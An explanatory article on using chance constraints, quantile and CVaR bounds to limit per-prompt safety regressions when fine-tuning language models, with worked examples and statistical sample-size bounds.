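# Chance constraints on safety regressions in language-model fine-tuning

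## Why fine-tuning can damage safety, and how an average hides it

A chance constraint on safety regressions limits how many safety-related prompts a language model may become markedly worse at when a developer trains it further for some other purpose. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proposed it as an alternative to the usual practice of keeping the average safety loss low, because an average can hide marked regressions on individual prompts.

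### Fine-tuning, loss and degradation

A developer who wants a language model for a particular job usually starts with an existing one. A company has already trained this model on a huge body of text and then taught it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, a stage known as alignment. The developer then fine-tunes the model, which means training it a little more on examples of the job. In supervised fine-tuning, the kind discussed here, each example pairs a prompt with the response the developer wants, such as a film review with the word "positive" or a school maths problem with its solution.

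A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiply the probabilities of the tokens in a response y and the result is p(y | x), the probability of the whole response given the prompt x. The loss on that example is the negative logarithm:

loss = −log p(y | x)

This is the cross-entropy loss, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A response with probability 1 has a loss of 0, one with probability 1/2 has a loss of about 0.69 nats, and one with probability 1/1000 has a loss of about 6.9 nats. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the loss of a response is the sum of the losses of its tokens. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in small steps that lower the average loss over the task examples.

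That average doesn't measure whether the model refuses dangerous requests. A parameter that helps the model classify film reviews may also affect its refusals, and training will change it without accounting for that effect. To detect the effect, the developer needs a second set of examples, the safety dataset, which pairs each prompt with a safe response worth preserving, such as a refusal. Entesari and Fazlyab took 5,000 such pairs from BeaverTails, a public collection of prompts and answers with safety labels, using only answers labeled "safe".

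The developer also needs something to compare with: the reference model, meaning the model as it stood just before fine-tuning. (In Entesari and Fazlyab's experiments this isn't the model as downloaded. They first train it on the safety dataset, and the result of that training is the reference.) Write p₀ for the reference model's probabilities and p for those of the fine-tuned model. The degradation on one safety example is then

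Δ = log p₀(y | x) − log p(y | x)

which is the fine-tuned model's loss minus the reference model's loss. A positive Δ means that the safe response has become less likely. The new probability is the old one times e^(−Δ), so a degradation of 0.1 nats cuts it by about 10%, 0.69 nats halves it, and 1.9 nats leaves only 15% of it.

Subtracting the reference model's loss works better than capping the loss itself, because some safe responses have a high loss for reasons unrelated to fine-tuning. Suppose one refusal is a stock sentence with a loss of 2 nats under the reference model. Another is a careful paragraph with a loss of 40 nats, because a paragraph can be worded in many ways and the model spreads its probability over them. After fine-tuning, the losses are 5 and 40. A cap of 10 nats would flag the paragraph, whose loss hasn't changed, and pass the stock sentence, whose probability has fallen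 by a factor of about 20. Subtracting gives a degradation of 3 nats for the sentence and 0 for the paragraph, which correctly identifies the sentence as the response that fine-tuning damaged. Entesari and Fazlyab write that the relative quantity separates the damage done by fine-tuning from the intrinsic difficulty of the example.

It doesn't remove every trace of the example, though. The loss is a sum over tokens, so tiny increases per token add up in a long response. An increase of 0.001 nats on each of 200 tokens adds up to 0.2 nats, twice the largest degradation that Entesari and Fazlyab allow in their main experiments.

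### Harmless data, weaker refusals

Fine-tuning can damage a model's safety even when the new training data is harmless. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass over Alpaca, a public set of general-purpose instructions and answers. The share of harmful prompts that drew a maximally harmful answer rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat.

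Later work has mostly confirmed this, with some complications. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on versions of Alpaca and a similar dataset, Dolly, that contained no safety-related questions. They trained each combination of model and dataset with five random seeds and tested the resulting models on 440 unsafe instructions from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, where a classifier judged whether each answer gave substantial help with the request. The share of requests fulfilled rose substantially in every combination, but the size of the rise depended partly on the seed. After four passes over Dolly, Llama fulfilled 73% of the unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another.

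Fraser and colleagues also tested whether training itself caused the damage. They had Llama answer the Alpaca and Dolly questions, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. Harmfulness was far lower than after training on the human-written answers, and after one pass over the Dolly questions it was lower than before fine-tuning. So the new content seems to cause most of the damage.

The one exception was GPT-4o-mini, whose harmfulness went down when Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned it through OpenAI's own service. They suspect that OpenAI adds its own safeguards behind the interface. If they are right, the erosion of safety comes from fine-tuning without such safeguards, not from fine-tuning in general.

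The effect also occurs in audio models. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless audio raised the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's refusals) from single digits to as much as 87.12%. This figure is closer to a worst case than a typical one, because the researchers used a filter to select the audio.

To explain why alignment is so easy to disturb, *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier studies that locate it in the first few tokens of a response and in sparse regions of the parameters. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence consistent with this. Wang and colleagues compared an aligned model with its unaligned counterpart on harmful prompts and picked out 50 tokens to which the aligned model gives more probability, among them "cannot", "but" and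 "assistant". In the unaligned Qwen2.5-7B, boosting these tokens cut the success rate of harmful prompts from 33.5% to 0.5%, and blocking them raised it to 41.5%, while doing the same to random tokens changed little. In a separate run, they fine-tuned the aligned version on maths problems with harmful examples mixed in, and the probability of the 50 tokens fell during training, along with the model's safety rate. Δ is built from probabilities of safe wording, and these results give some reason to think that a fall in such probabilities goes with worse behaviour, although Wang and colleagues measured single tokens and not whole refusals.

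### Holding down the mean

If fine-tuning ignores safety, the obvious remedy is to put safety into the objective. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, write this out in its standard form: minimise the expected loss on the task, subject to the expected loss on safety examples staying below a limit. In practice they replace the limit with a penalty and minimise

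task loss + λ × safety loss

where the weight λ sets how much task performance the developer will give up for safety. They prove that raising λ narrows the gap between the model's expected safety loss and the lowest value attainable, up to an error that depends on how well the available safety data matches the original alignment data. The price is a looser guarantee on the task. Both guarantees concern expected losses, and neither says anything about a particular prompt.

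Chen and colleagues bound the loss itself, whereas the version in Entesari and Fazlyab's paper bounds the mean of Δ. On a fixed safety dataset the two constraints are equivalent. The mean of Δ is the mean loss of the fine-tuned model minus the mean loss of the reference model, and the second term is a constant, so subtracting it only shifts the limit. Removing each example's own difficulty, as described above, therefore makes a difference only if we count examples individually instead of averaging them.

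A related remedy penalises the distance between the two models' output probabilities, also averaged over prompts. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) describe a fixed penalty of this kind as the most common defence, but object that it treats every training example alike.

The trouble with a mean is that gains on some examples pay for losses on others. Suppose that fine-tuning improves 95% of the safety examples by 0.1 nats each and worsens the remaining 5% by 1.9 nats each. The mean degradation is

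0.95 × (−0.1) + 0.05 × 1.9 = −0.095 + 0.095 = 0

A developer who required the mean not to rise at all would accept this model. In a safety dataset of 5,000 examples, 4,750 safe responses have become about 10% more likely, which hardly matters if the model was already giving them. For the other 250, a safe response that had a probability of 0.60 now has a probability of 0.09.

The smaller the damaged group, the more each example in it can degrade without changing the mean. If the other 99% of examples improve by the same 0.1 nats, the remaining 1% could each degrade by 9.9 nats, a fall in probability by a factor of about 20,000, and the mean change would still be zero. A penalty on the mean doesn't help, because the penalty's gradient gives each example's gradient the same weight of 1/n, whether that example has degraded by 5 nats or improved.

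### Proposition 2.1

One could reply that the example cheats, since it relies on improvements that cancel the harm. Entesari and Fazlyab's Proposition 2.1 makes the point without any cancellation. They take a nonnegative random variable Z to stand for the degradation of a randomly drawn example, so that no example improves. Let μ be the limit on the mean, τ the largest acceptable degradation, and α a share of the examples, with τ greater than μ. The proposition says that if ατ < μ, there is a Z with

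E[Z] ≤ μ and P(Z > τ) ≥ α

In words: the mean respects its limit while at least a share α of the examples degrade by more than the acceptable amount.

The proof constructs such a Z from two values. Z equals τ + η with probability α, for some small positive η, and is zero otherwise. Its mean is α(τ + η), and the share above τ is exactly α. Choosing η no larger than μ/α − τ keeps the mean at or below μ.

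For example, take τ = 0.1 and α = 0.05, the values from Entesari and Fazlyab's main experiments, and a limit on the mean of μ = 0.02 nats. Then η can be as large as 0.02/0.05 − 0.1 = 0.3. So 5% of the examples can degrade by 0.4 nats, which cuts the probability of each of their safe responses by a third, and the mean still meets the limit if the other 95% don't change.

The condition ατ < μ allows a share α of the examples to sit just above τ. Those examples alone contribute slightly more than ατ to the mean, so the limit μ on the mean has to be larger than ατ. The other condition, μ < τ, rules out the trivial case of a limit above τ, which would allow every example to exceed the threshold.

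The mean bound does work when μ ≤ ατ. If Z is never negative and its mean is at most ατ, Markov's inequality implies that the share of examples above τ is less than α. With the values above, a limit of 0.005 nats would be enough. But that limit would also reject a model whose degradation was 0.01 nats on every safety example, which is a change of 1% in each probability and a tenth of what τ allows. A mean limit can therefore be too loose about concentrated damage or too strict about damage spread thinly, depending on where it is set.

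For Δ itself, no limit on the mean, however tight, limits the share of examples above τ, because Δ can be negative and improvements on some examples can offset regressions on others. In the earlier example, the mean was zero, well under 0.005, yet 5% of the examples had degraded by 1.9 nats.

Proposition 2.1 shows that a mean bound can miss regressions, but it doesn't show that this happens in trained models. The two-valued Z is a constructed example, and gradient descent may never produce a distribution like it. If fine-tuning damaged all safety examples about equally, the mean would be a good summary.

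The damage appears to be uneven. Goel and colleagues scored a model on 11 categories of harm and found that fine-tuning on harmless data raised harmfulness in several of them, while explicitly harmful data raised it in nearly all. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) also describes degradation that varies by type of test and model family. On a measure of needless refusals, fine-tuned Qwen models did worse than their originals by 20.1 percentage points on average, while fine-tuned Llama models did slightly better. Fraser and colleagues scored the toxicity of answers that complied with hate-speech prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1. After Mistral was fine-tuned on Dolly, its mean score was fairly low, around 0.3, but some answers scored about 0.9.

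These results are suggestive, and they make the two-valued example look less contrived. But they come from measuring generated text, mostly from models trained without a safety constraint. A direct test would fine-tune a model under a mean constraint and then plot Δ for every safety example, to see whether a small group of examples accounts for most of the harm.

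## What the chance constraint bounds and what it leaves open

A limit on the mean fails when many small changes dilute or cancel a few large regressions. A chance constraint avoids this by counting the regressions instead of averaging them. Entesari and Fazlyab require

P(Δ ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − α

Here the fine-tuned model is fixed and the probability is over a random choice of safety example. The threshold τ is the largest acceptable degradation, and an example is a violation if its degradation Δ exceeds τ. The largest fraction of examples that may be violations is α. On a dataset of 5,000 examples with α = 0.05, a model passes if it has at most 250 violations.

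### The constraint as a limit on a quantile

Sort the 5,000 degradations from smallest to largest. At most 250 of them exceed τ exactly when the 4,750th is no larger than τ. The chance constraint is therefore a limit on a quantile: the (1 − α)-quantile of Δ must be at most τ. In risk management this quantile goes by the name of value at risk, or VaR. Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, define it, for a random variable Z, as

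VaR(Z; 1 − α) = the smallest γ for which P(Z ≤ γ) ≥ 1 − α

The equivalence follows from this definition. If P(Δ ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − α, then τ is a candidate for γ, so the smallest candidate is at most τ. Conversely, if the smallest candidate γ is at most τ, then P(Δ ≤ τ) ≥ P(Δ ≤ γ) ≥ 1 − α.

The chance constraint bounds the distribution of degradations at one point. With τ = 0.1 and α = 0.05, at least 95% of the examples must have a degradation of 0.1 nats or less. The constraint does not limit how the degradations are spread below or above 0.1.

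Geng and Xie trace the first chance-constrained program to a 1958 article by Charnes and co-authors. Charnes and Cooper followed it in 1959 with "Chance-constrained programming", which Entesari and Fazlyab cite. In the general form, a planner chooses a decision x before learning the value of a random quantity ξ, and requires f(x, ξ) ≤ 0 to hold with probability at least 1 − α. Power-grid operators use such constraints to plan for uncertain renewable supply. In fine-tuning, x is the model's parameters, ξ is the safety example, and f is Δ − τ.

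The analogy with a power grid is imperfect. A grid that meets its condition 95% of the time falls short on occasional days that nobody can predict, whereas a fine-tuned model that meets its condition on 95% of a safety dataset falls short on the same prompts every time someone uses them.

### How strict is a threshold of 0.1 nats?

Entesari and Fazlyab's main experiments use a threshold of 0.1 nats, at which a safe response keeps about 90% of its original probability.

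This reading assumes that the loss is a sum over the tokens of the response. Many training programs average over tokens instead, which makes the same threshold much looser. For a response of 100 tokens, a threshold of 0.1 nats on the summed loss allows an average rise of 0.001 nats per token. On the averaged loss, it allows 0.1 nats per token, or 10 nats in all, so the probability of the response could fall by a factor of about 22,000 without exceeding the threshold.

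Entesari and Fazlyab define the loss as the sum and call τ "an absolute budget in nats", which fits that definition. They don't state whether their training code also computes the sum. A developer who wants to reuse their settings would have to find this out first, because the same τ could be very strict or very loose depending on which loss the code computes.

Neither convention is ideal. With the summed loss, tiny changes on many tokens can push a long response over the threshold. Such responses may then use up the tolerated 5%, leaving no room for short refusals with real damage.

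The averaged loss has the opposite weakness. Suppose the probability of the first token of a 100-token refusal falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and nothing else changes. The loss on that token rises by ln 9, or about 2.2 nats. The summed loss rises by the same amount, which is a clear violation. The averaged loss rises by only 0.022 nats, well under the threshold, although the model will now usually start its answer some other way. Averaging again hides a large change, this time within a single response. This matters because the evidence described earlier indicates that safety training depends heavily on the first few tokens.

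The same τ also allows a larger proportional increase in the probability of other responses when the reference model is already confident in its refusal. A refusal with probability 0.95 drops to 0.86 when its loss rises by 0.1 nats, so the combined probability of all other responses nearly triples, from 0.05 to 0.14. If the refusal starts at 0.60, the others rise only from 0.40 to 0.46. Entesari and Fazlyab also applied their method to a safer reference model, which they had aligned with another defence called Antibody. The method preserved that model's safety less tightly than the standard reference model's, and one reason they offer is that a reference with lower loss plausibly needs a smaller τ.

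The other setting, α, is a share of the safety dataset, and it represents a share of users' prompts only if the dataset resembles them. It also isn't a rate of harmful answers. For example, a model that used to refuse with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" might now use "I can't assist with this request". If the dataset contains only the first sentence, Δ may be large even though the model is as safe as before. Entesari and Fazlyab list this dependence on fixed texts as a limitation and propose that later work apply the constraint to scores of the model's own answers.

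Their own tests give little guidance on choosing τ or α. They fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-4B to classify film reviews, with harmful examples making up half of the training data, and varied one setting at a time. As τ went from 0 to 0.2, the share of test prompts whose answers a classifier flagged as harmful stayed between 31% and 35%. As α went from 0.01 to 0.2, the share stayed between 30% and 32%. Changing the random seed produces differences of about this size.

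### Severity, clustering and the reference model

A chance constraint doesn't limit how bad a violation is. Suppose τ = 0.1 and α = 0.05, and a model degrades 4% of the safety examples by 10 nats, which practically eliminates those responses, while leaving the rest unchanged. The model passes because 4% is below α. A model that degrades 6% by 0.11 nats and leaves the rest unchanged fails, even though the probability of each degraded response falls by only about a tenth.

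One remedy is to add constraints at higher thresholds, for instance that no more than 0.1% of examples degrade by over 1 nat. Each additional pair of τ and α fixes another point of the distribution. (In actual training the problem is milder, because the smooth functions that replace the count do respond to the size of a violation.)

Violations can also cluster. Suppose 200 of the 5,000 safety examples (4%) concern self-harm. The model could degrade badly on every one of them and still satisfy the constraint, with 50 violations to spare. Such clustering is plausible, since Goel and colleagues found that fine-tuning damage differs between categories of harm.

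A developer can guard against it with a separate constraint for each category k:

P(Δ ≤ τ | category k) ≥ 1 − α

Separate constraints for each category resemble what Geng and Xie call individual chance constraints, each of which can have its own tolerance. If every example belongs to exactly one category, the overall share of violations is a weighted average of the categories' shares, so meeting all the separate constraints implies meeting the pooled one. If categories overlap, this no longer follows, and the developer should keep the pooled constraint as well. In the example, at most 10 of the 200 self-harm prompts could be violations.

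Each of the separate constraints rests on far fewer examples, which makes its share harder to estimate. Also, the simple formula Entesari and Fazlyab use to correct each training step requires a single constraint.

Finally, the constraint can only preserve the safety the reference model already had. If the reference gives a refusal a probability of 0.02 and the fine-tuned model gives it 0.019, Δ is about 0.05 and the example does not count as a violation, though both models almost never produce that refusal. A model identical to its reference has Δ = 0 everywhere and passes for any τ and α, however dangerous it is. This matters in practice because the reference version of Llama-3.1-8B in Entesari and Fazlyab's experiments gave answers flagged as harmful to 79% of the test prompts. They also present it as an advantage that the constraint does not depend on how safe the reference is, since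 a developer can combine it with any method of producing a safer one.

The choice of reference also matters when a developer fine-tunes repeatedly. If each new model becomes the reference for the next round, a response could lose 0.1 nats of log-probability in each of ten rounds without ever counting as a violation, and end up with 37% of its original probability. Measuring every round against the first aligned model would prevent this.

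### Expected cost in Safe RLHF

Other researchers have tried to keep safety under control with different constraints, mostly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). There, the language model writes answers, a reward model trained on human preferences scores them, and training pushes the scores up. *Safe RLHF* (2023) adds a cost model, which scores how harmful an answer is. Training then maximises the expected reward, with a penalty for moving far from the reference model, subject to

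E[c(x, y)] ≤ d

where c(x, y) is the cost of answer y to prompt x, and d is the limit. During training, a moving average of the cost model's scores serves as an estimate of the left-hand side, and a multiplier on the cost adjusts to enforce the limit.

Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, start by requiring every possible answer to have a cost of at most 0. They say this requirement is hard to solve with neural networks and that many earlier works relaxed it to a constraint on expected cost. A chance constraint lies between the two because it requires an acceptable result on most examples but not all.

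Expected cost has the same weakness as mean degradation, because very safe answers can make up for harmful ones in the average.

The Safe RLHF constraint is better in one respect, though, because it applies to answers the model writes itself. A harmful answer counts as damage whatever its wording, and a new way of refusing doesn't.

Later methods still constrain the expected cost but change other parts of the approach. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model meets the constraint, and adds a statistical test. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model generates text.

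### CVaR and the size of the worst regressions

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, measures the severity that a chance constraint leaves out. For degradations it is the average Δ over the worst α share of examples. One can compute it without sorting, as

CVaR(Δ) = the minimum over t of { t + E[max(Δ − t, 0)] / α }

Raising t slightly increases the first term at rate 1 and decreases the second at rate P(Δ > t)/α, so the two balance when exactly a share α of the examples lies above t. That makes t the (1 − α)-quantile, and the second term then adds the average amount by which the worst α share exceeds it. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the mirror image of this formula for rewards, where the bad outcomes are the low ones.

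The average of the worst 5% can't be smaller than the value at which the worst 5% begins. A model with a CVaR of at most τ therefore always satisfies the chance constraint with the same τ and α, which is why CVaR can also stand in for the count during training. The reverse doesn't hold, as three invented models show for τ = 0.1 and α = 0.05:

| Change on the safety examples | Mean Δ | Share above 0.1 nats | CVaR, worst 5% |
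|---|---|---|---|
| 4% degrade by 10 nats, the rest don't change | 0.40 | 4% (passes) | 8.0 |
| 6% degrade by 0.11 nats, the rest don't change | 0.007 | 6% (fails) | 0.11 |
| 5% degrade by 1.9 nats, the rest improve by 0.1 | 0 | 5% (passes) | 1.9 |

The last row is the model used earlier to show the weakness of the mean. It also passes the chance constraint at α = 0.05, but one more violation would make it fail. A CVaR limit of 0.1 nats rejects all three models, with the narrowest margin for the one with slight damage.

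This sensitivity means that a single response can use up the whole CVaR allowance of 0.1 nats. In a dataset of 5,000 examples, the worst 5% are 250 examples, so one long response that degrades by 25 nats adds 25/250 = 0.1 nats by itself. The chance constraint counts the same response as one of the 250 allowed violations. Someone who suspects that the safety dataset contains a few odd or mislabeled examples might therefore prefer the chance constraint.

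*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) brought CVaR into RLHF as an objective to optimise instead of a constraint. The experiments used GPT-2 and GPT-J 6B, both small and old by current standards, on three text-generation tasks. The resulting models avoided toxic text better when given toxic prompts, and also did better than ordinary RLHF over all prompts.

In Liu and colleagues' formulation of this objective, the bad tail consists of answers. For each prompt, training uses the worst α share of the model's possible answers, then averages the results over prompts. This protects against an occasional bad answer to a prompt the model usually handles well, but not against the model becoming worse on a small group of prompts, because gains on other prompts can offset those losses in the average. Entesari and Fazlyab have one fixed response per safety example, so their tail consists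 of damaged examples.

Liu and colleagues also removed the need to fix α before training, as a chance constraint requires. Their model takes the risk level as an input, so a medical service and a creative-writing tool could run the same model with different settings.

### Stochastic dominance over a reference model

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing the new model's whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. Its method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), builds on first-order stochastic dominance. By this standard, the new model is at least as safe as the reference if it is no more likely than the reference to exceed any given level of cost. Equivalently, every quantile of its costs is no higher than the same quantile for the reference.

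Full dominance is hard to enforce, so RAD uses a sum of gaps between quantiles. Write Q_ref(q) and Q_new(q) for the q-quantiles of the two cost distributions. The constraint is

∫ max(Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q), 0) dq ≥ m

where the integral runs over q from 0 to 1 and m is a margin that the developer sets. The integrand is positive where the new model has the lower cost and zero everywhere else.

The inequality sets a minimum for the total improvement but no maximum on how much worse the new model may be at other quantiles. Suppose costs fall by 20 at the lower 90% of quantiles and rise by 500 at the top 10%. The integral is 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the model passes with a margin of 10, although its mean cost has risen by 32. A true dominance constraint would instead require the integral of max(Q_new(q) − Q_ref(q), 0) to be zero.

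Chittepu and colleagues state that their quantity doesn't certify dominance by itself. Their guarantee of lower risk holds in full only if the opposite integral is zero, and they write that it typically approaches zero as training converges. Their comparisons give only the difference between the two integrals, so a reader can't tell how close to zero the opposite one came.

RAD can also weight the quantiles. Equal weights give the mean, and putting all the weight on the top tenth gives CVaR. With the CVaR weights, the model in the example would fail because all its improvements are in the lower 90%.

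To test the method, Chittepu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on Alpaca and used the result as the reference model. They trained a reward model and a cost model on human preferences from BeaverTails, and then trained seven versions of RAD with different weights and a margin of 10, using three random seeds for each. For comparison, they trained a Safe RLHF model with a limit of −10 on the expected cost, which matches RAD's margin because the reference model's mean cost was about 0.

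The cost model then classified answers to test prompts from BeaverTails. It rated 55% of the reference model's answers safe, 93% of Safe RLHF's, and 97% of those from the CVaR version of RAD. Four other versions scored between 94% and 96%. Chittepu and colleagues call the advantage over the baselines consistent, but equal weighting scored 92% and the VaR version 88%, both below Safe RLHF's 93%. The VaR version's score had a standard deviation of 10 points between seeds.

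The VaR version is the most similar to a chance constraint because it focuses on a single quantile (the 90th, slightly smoothed). Its poor and erratic result may mean that a single quantile gives too little information to train on, but this is weak evidence because the experiment used three seeds and a different training method.

Compared with Safe RLHF, the CVaR version had lower costs in the worst tenth but a higher average cost, and the reward model more often scored Safe RLHF's answers higher for helpfulness.

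The comparison on HarmBench is more independent than one scored by the cost model that guided training. HarmBench is a set of adversarial prompts that played no part in training, and GPT-4o-mini judged which of two answers was less harmful. The seven versions of RAD beat the reference model on 67% to 77% of prompts, and Safe RLHF beat it on 68%. Against Safe RLHF, the CVaR version of RAD won 29% of comparisons, tied 47% and lost 25%, a gap within the variation between seeds. Versions that raise the weight gradually towards the highest costs had the clearest advantage, and one of them won 30% and lost 21%. Giving more weight to the tail seems to help somewhat, but most of the gain over the reference model came from having a safety constraint at all.

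### When the same number of prompts fail

Expected cost, CVaR of costs and stochastic dominance depend only on the distribution of costs, not on which prompt produced each cost. A small calculation shows what this leaves out.

Suppose two models are tested on the same 100 prompts, with a cost of 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The reference model fails only on prompts 1 to 5, and the fine-tuned model fails only on prompts 6 to 10. Their cost distributions are identical, with a mean of 0.05, an average of 1 over the worst 5%, and the same quantiles, so each weakly dominates the other. But the fine-tuned model is worse than the reference model on five of the 100 prompts.

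Subtracting the costs prompt by prompt gives +1 on prompts 6 to 10, −1 on prompts 1 to 5 and 0 on the rest. So 5% of the prompts have regressed, which is exactly the share tolerated when α = 0.05. If instead each model failed on 30 prompts, with no prompt in common, the two distributions would again be identical, but 30% of the prompts would have regressed, six times what the constraint allows.

The chance constraint detects the change because it compares the two models on each example. CVaR would also detect it if applied to the differences, whose worst 5% average 1. The mean would still miss it, because the differences add up to zero. Pairing is easy for Entesari and Fazlyab because both models assign a probability to the same fixed response. In RLHF, each model writes its own answers and the cost varies from one attempt to the next, so a paired comparison would need several answers per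 prompt.

In terms of total harm, a model with five failures is no worse than another model with five failures. The chance constraint instead limits the share of prompts that regress, so a fine-tuned model can violate it while being safer overall. Suppose the reference model fails on 20 of 100 prompts and the fine-tuned model fails on only six others. The fine-tuned model is safer by any measure of the distribution, but it violates the chance constraint because 6% of the prompts have regressed.

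Whether this verdict is reasonable depends on the developer's goal. A developer who has tested the reference model and built filters around its known failures has good reason to worry about new ones, even when old ones disappear. If the goal is only to reduce harmful answers, the developer should limit the total directly.

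## Estimating the share for a fixed model

To check a chance constraint, a developer has to know the probability of a violation. Geng and Xie explain that calculating this probability exactly is intractable in general, and that Monte Carlo simulation, which means drawing random cases and counting violations, may be the only general method. For a language model, an exact calculation would require Δ for every safety prompt that anyone might write, so the developer estimates the probability from a sample of prompts instead.

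The calculations below assume that the developer chose the model before seeing the sample. They don't apply directly to examples the model has trained on, because training may have reduced violations on those particular examples.

### The empirical share and its error

Let p be the unknown probability of a violation, P(Δ > τ). Draw n safety examples independently and let K be the number of violations among them. The empirical share is

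p̂ = K/n

Each example contributes 1 to K with probability p and 0 otherwise, so K is np on average and p̂ is p on average. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased. The count follows the binomial distribution:

P(K = k) = C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k examples out of n. A single example's contribution has variance p(1 − p), and the variances of independent examples add up, so the standard error of p̂ (its typical distance from p) is

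√(p(1 − p)/n)

If p = 5%, the standard error is 0.31 percentage points for n = 5,000, the size of Entesari and Fazlyab's safety dataset. It is 0.82 points for n = 700, the number of held-out prompts they use to test the models' generated answers. Halving the standard error takes four times as many examples.

The models add no noise to this estimate. Miller (2024) points out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that an evaluation using a model's probabilities avoids the randomness of sampled answers. Scoring an example twice gives the same Δ, apart from rounding, so all the error comes from which examples are in the sample.

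### Is the dataset the target or a sample?

Suppose a model has 240 violations on the 5,000 safety examples. If the constraint concerns only these examples, the share is exactly 4.8% and the model passes at α = 5%. If the examples represent prompts that users will send in future, 4.8% is only an estimate. The true share could easily be 5.2%, so the count doesn't establish that the model meets the constraint.

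Entesari and Fazlyab define the probability over the safety dataset itself, a finite list of prompts and responses. Taken literally, this makes the empirical share equal to the probability. Miller, writing about evaluations in general, instead treats the questions as random draws from an unseen, infinite "super-population". A developer who wants to know how a model will behave in use needs something like Miller's view.

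A larger sample doesn't help if the dataset differs from what users send. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) pairs prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers with responses from an older model, Alpaca-7B. A random sample of these pairs supports conclusions about further pairs made in the same way.

### How many examples a small α needs

The easiest case is a sample with no violations at all. A model whose true share is p produces such a sample with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is at most α, the developer needs n large enough that a model with a share of α would produce a clean sample at most 5% of the time:

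(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For α = 5% the smallest such n is 59, and for α = 1% it is 299. This n is roughly 3/α, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. Checking the stricter extra constraint suggested earlier, that no more than 0.1% of examples degrade by over 1 nat, would take 2,995 examples with no such regression.

The 95% means that if a developer used the procedure on many samples, the bound would be correct for at least 95% of them. It isn't the probability that this particular model meets the constraint, a misreading that *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) describes as common.

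These are minimum sample sizes, and a developer who uses them will reject many acceptable models. A model with a true share of 2% will have no violations in 59 examples only 30% of the time. With a larger sample, the developer can accept some violations under a 5% limit, one if the sample has at least 93 examples and four if it has at least 181.

### Exact and Hoeffding bounds

The same reasoning gives a bound for any number of violations. After seeing k violations in n examples, find the share p_U at which a count of k or fewer would have probability δ:

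P(K ≤ k) = δ, where K is binomial with n draws and probability p_U

This is the upper Clopper–Pearson bound, also called the exact binomial bound. If the true share were above p_U, a count of k or lower would occur with probability less than δ. The confidence level is therefore at least 1 − δ for every n and every p. With k = 0, the equation becomes (1 − p_U)ⁿ = δ, the calculation above.

Software often returns a two-sided interval, as in Bowyer and colleagues' version, which puts δ/2 on each side. This requires more examples (72 instead of 59, and 368 instead of 299) to provide a lower limit that a safety constraint doesn't use.

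A simpler alternative is Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result from 1963. With confidence 1 − δ,

p ≤ p̂ + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

For n = 5,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is √(2.996/10,000), or about 1.7 percentage points. The table compares the two upper bounds at 95% confidence.

| Examples | Violations | Empirical share | Exact bound | Hoeffding bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 0% | 5.0% | 15.9% |
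| 299 | 0 | 0% | 1.0% | 7.1% |
| 700 | 35 | 5% | 6.6% | 9.6% |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.06% | 1.7% |
| 5,000 | 250 | 5% | 5.5% | 6.7% |

Hoeffding's margin is wide because it doesn't depend on p. It has to cover the worst case, p = 1/2, where each example has a variance of 0.25. At p = 5% the variance is 0.0475, about a fifth as large.

With 5,000 examples, the exact bound confirms a 5% limit if the model has at most 224 violations, while Hoeffding's bound allows only 163. Hoeffding's bound can't confirm a 1% limit with this sample because its margin alone exceeds 1%. Even with no violations, it would need 14,979 examples. The sample size it needs grows with 1/α², whereas the exact bound's grows with 1/α. Hoeffding's bound is still useful in theoretical work because it is a simple formula that applies to the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, not just a count.

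Even with the exact bound, a model's true share must be somewhat below the limit for it to pass reliably. A model with a true share of exactly 5% will have more than 224 violations, and so fail, about 95% of the time. To pass with 90% probability, a model needs a true share of about 4.1%.

The usual approximate interval, p̂ plus or minus a multiple of its standard error, works well for 250 violations in 5,000 but badly when violations are rare. Bowyer and colleagues point out that when a model gets every question right, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a point. If the true share is 1%, a sample of 100 examples has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, chance of containing no violations. In more than a third of such samples, the interval would therefore be "0% ± 0" and miss the true value.

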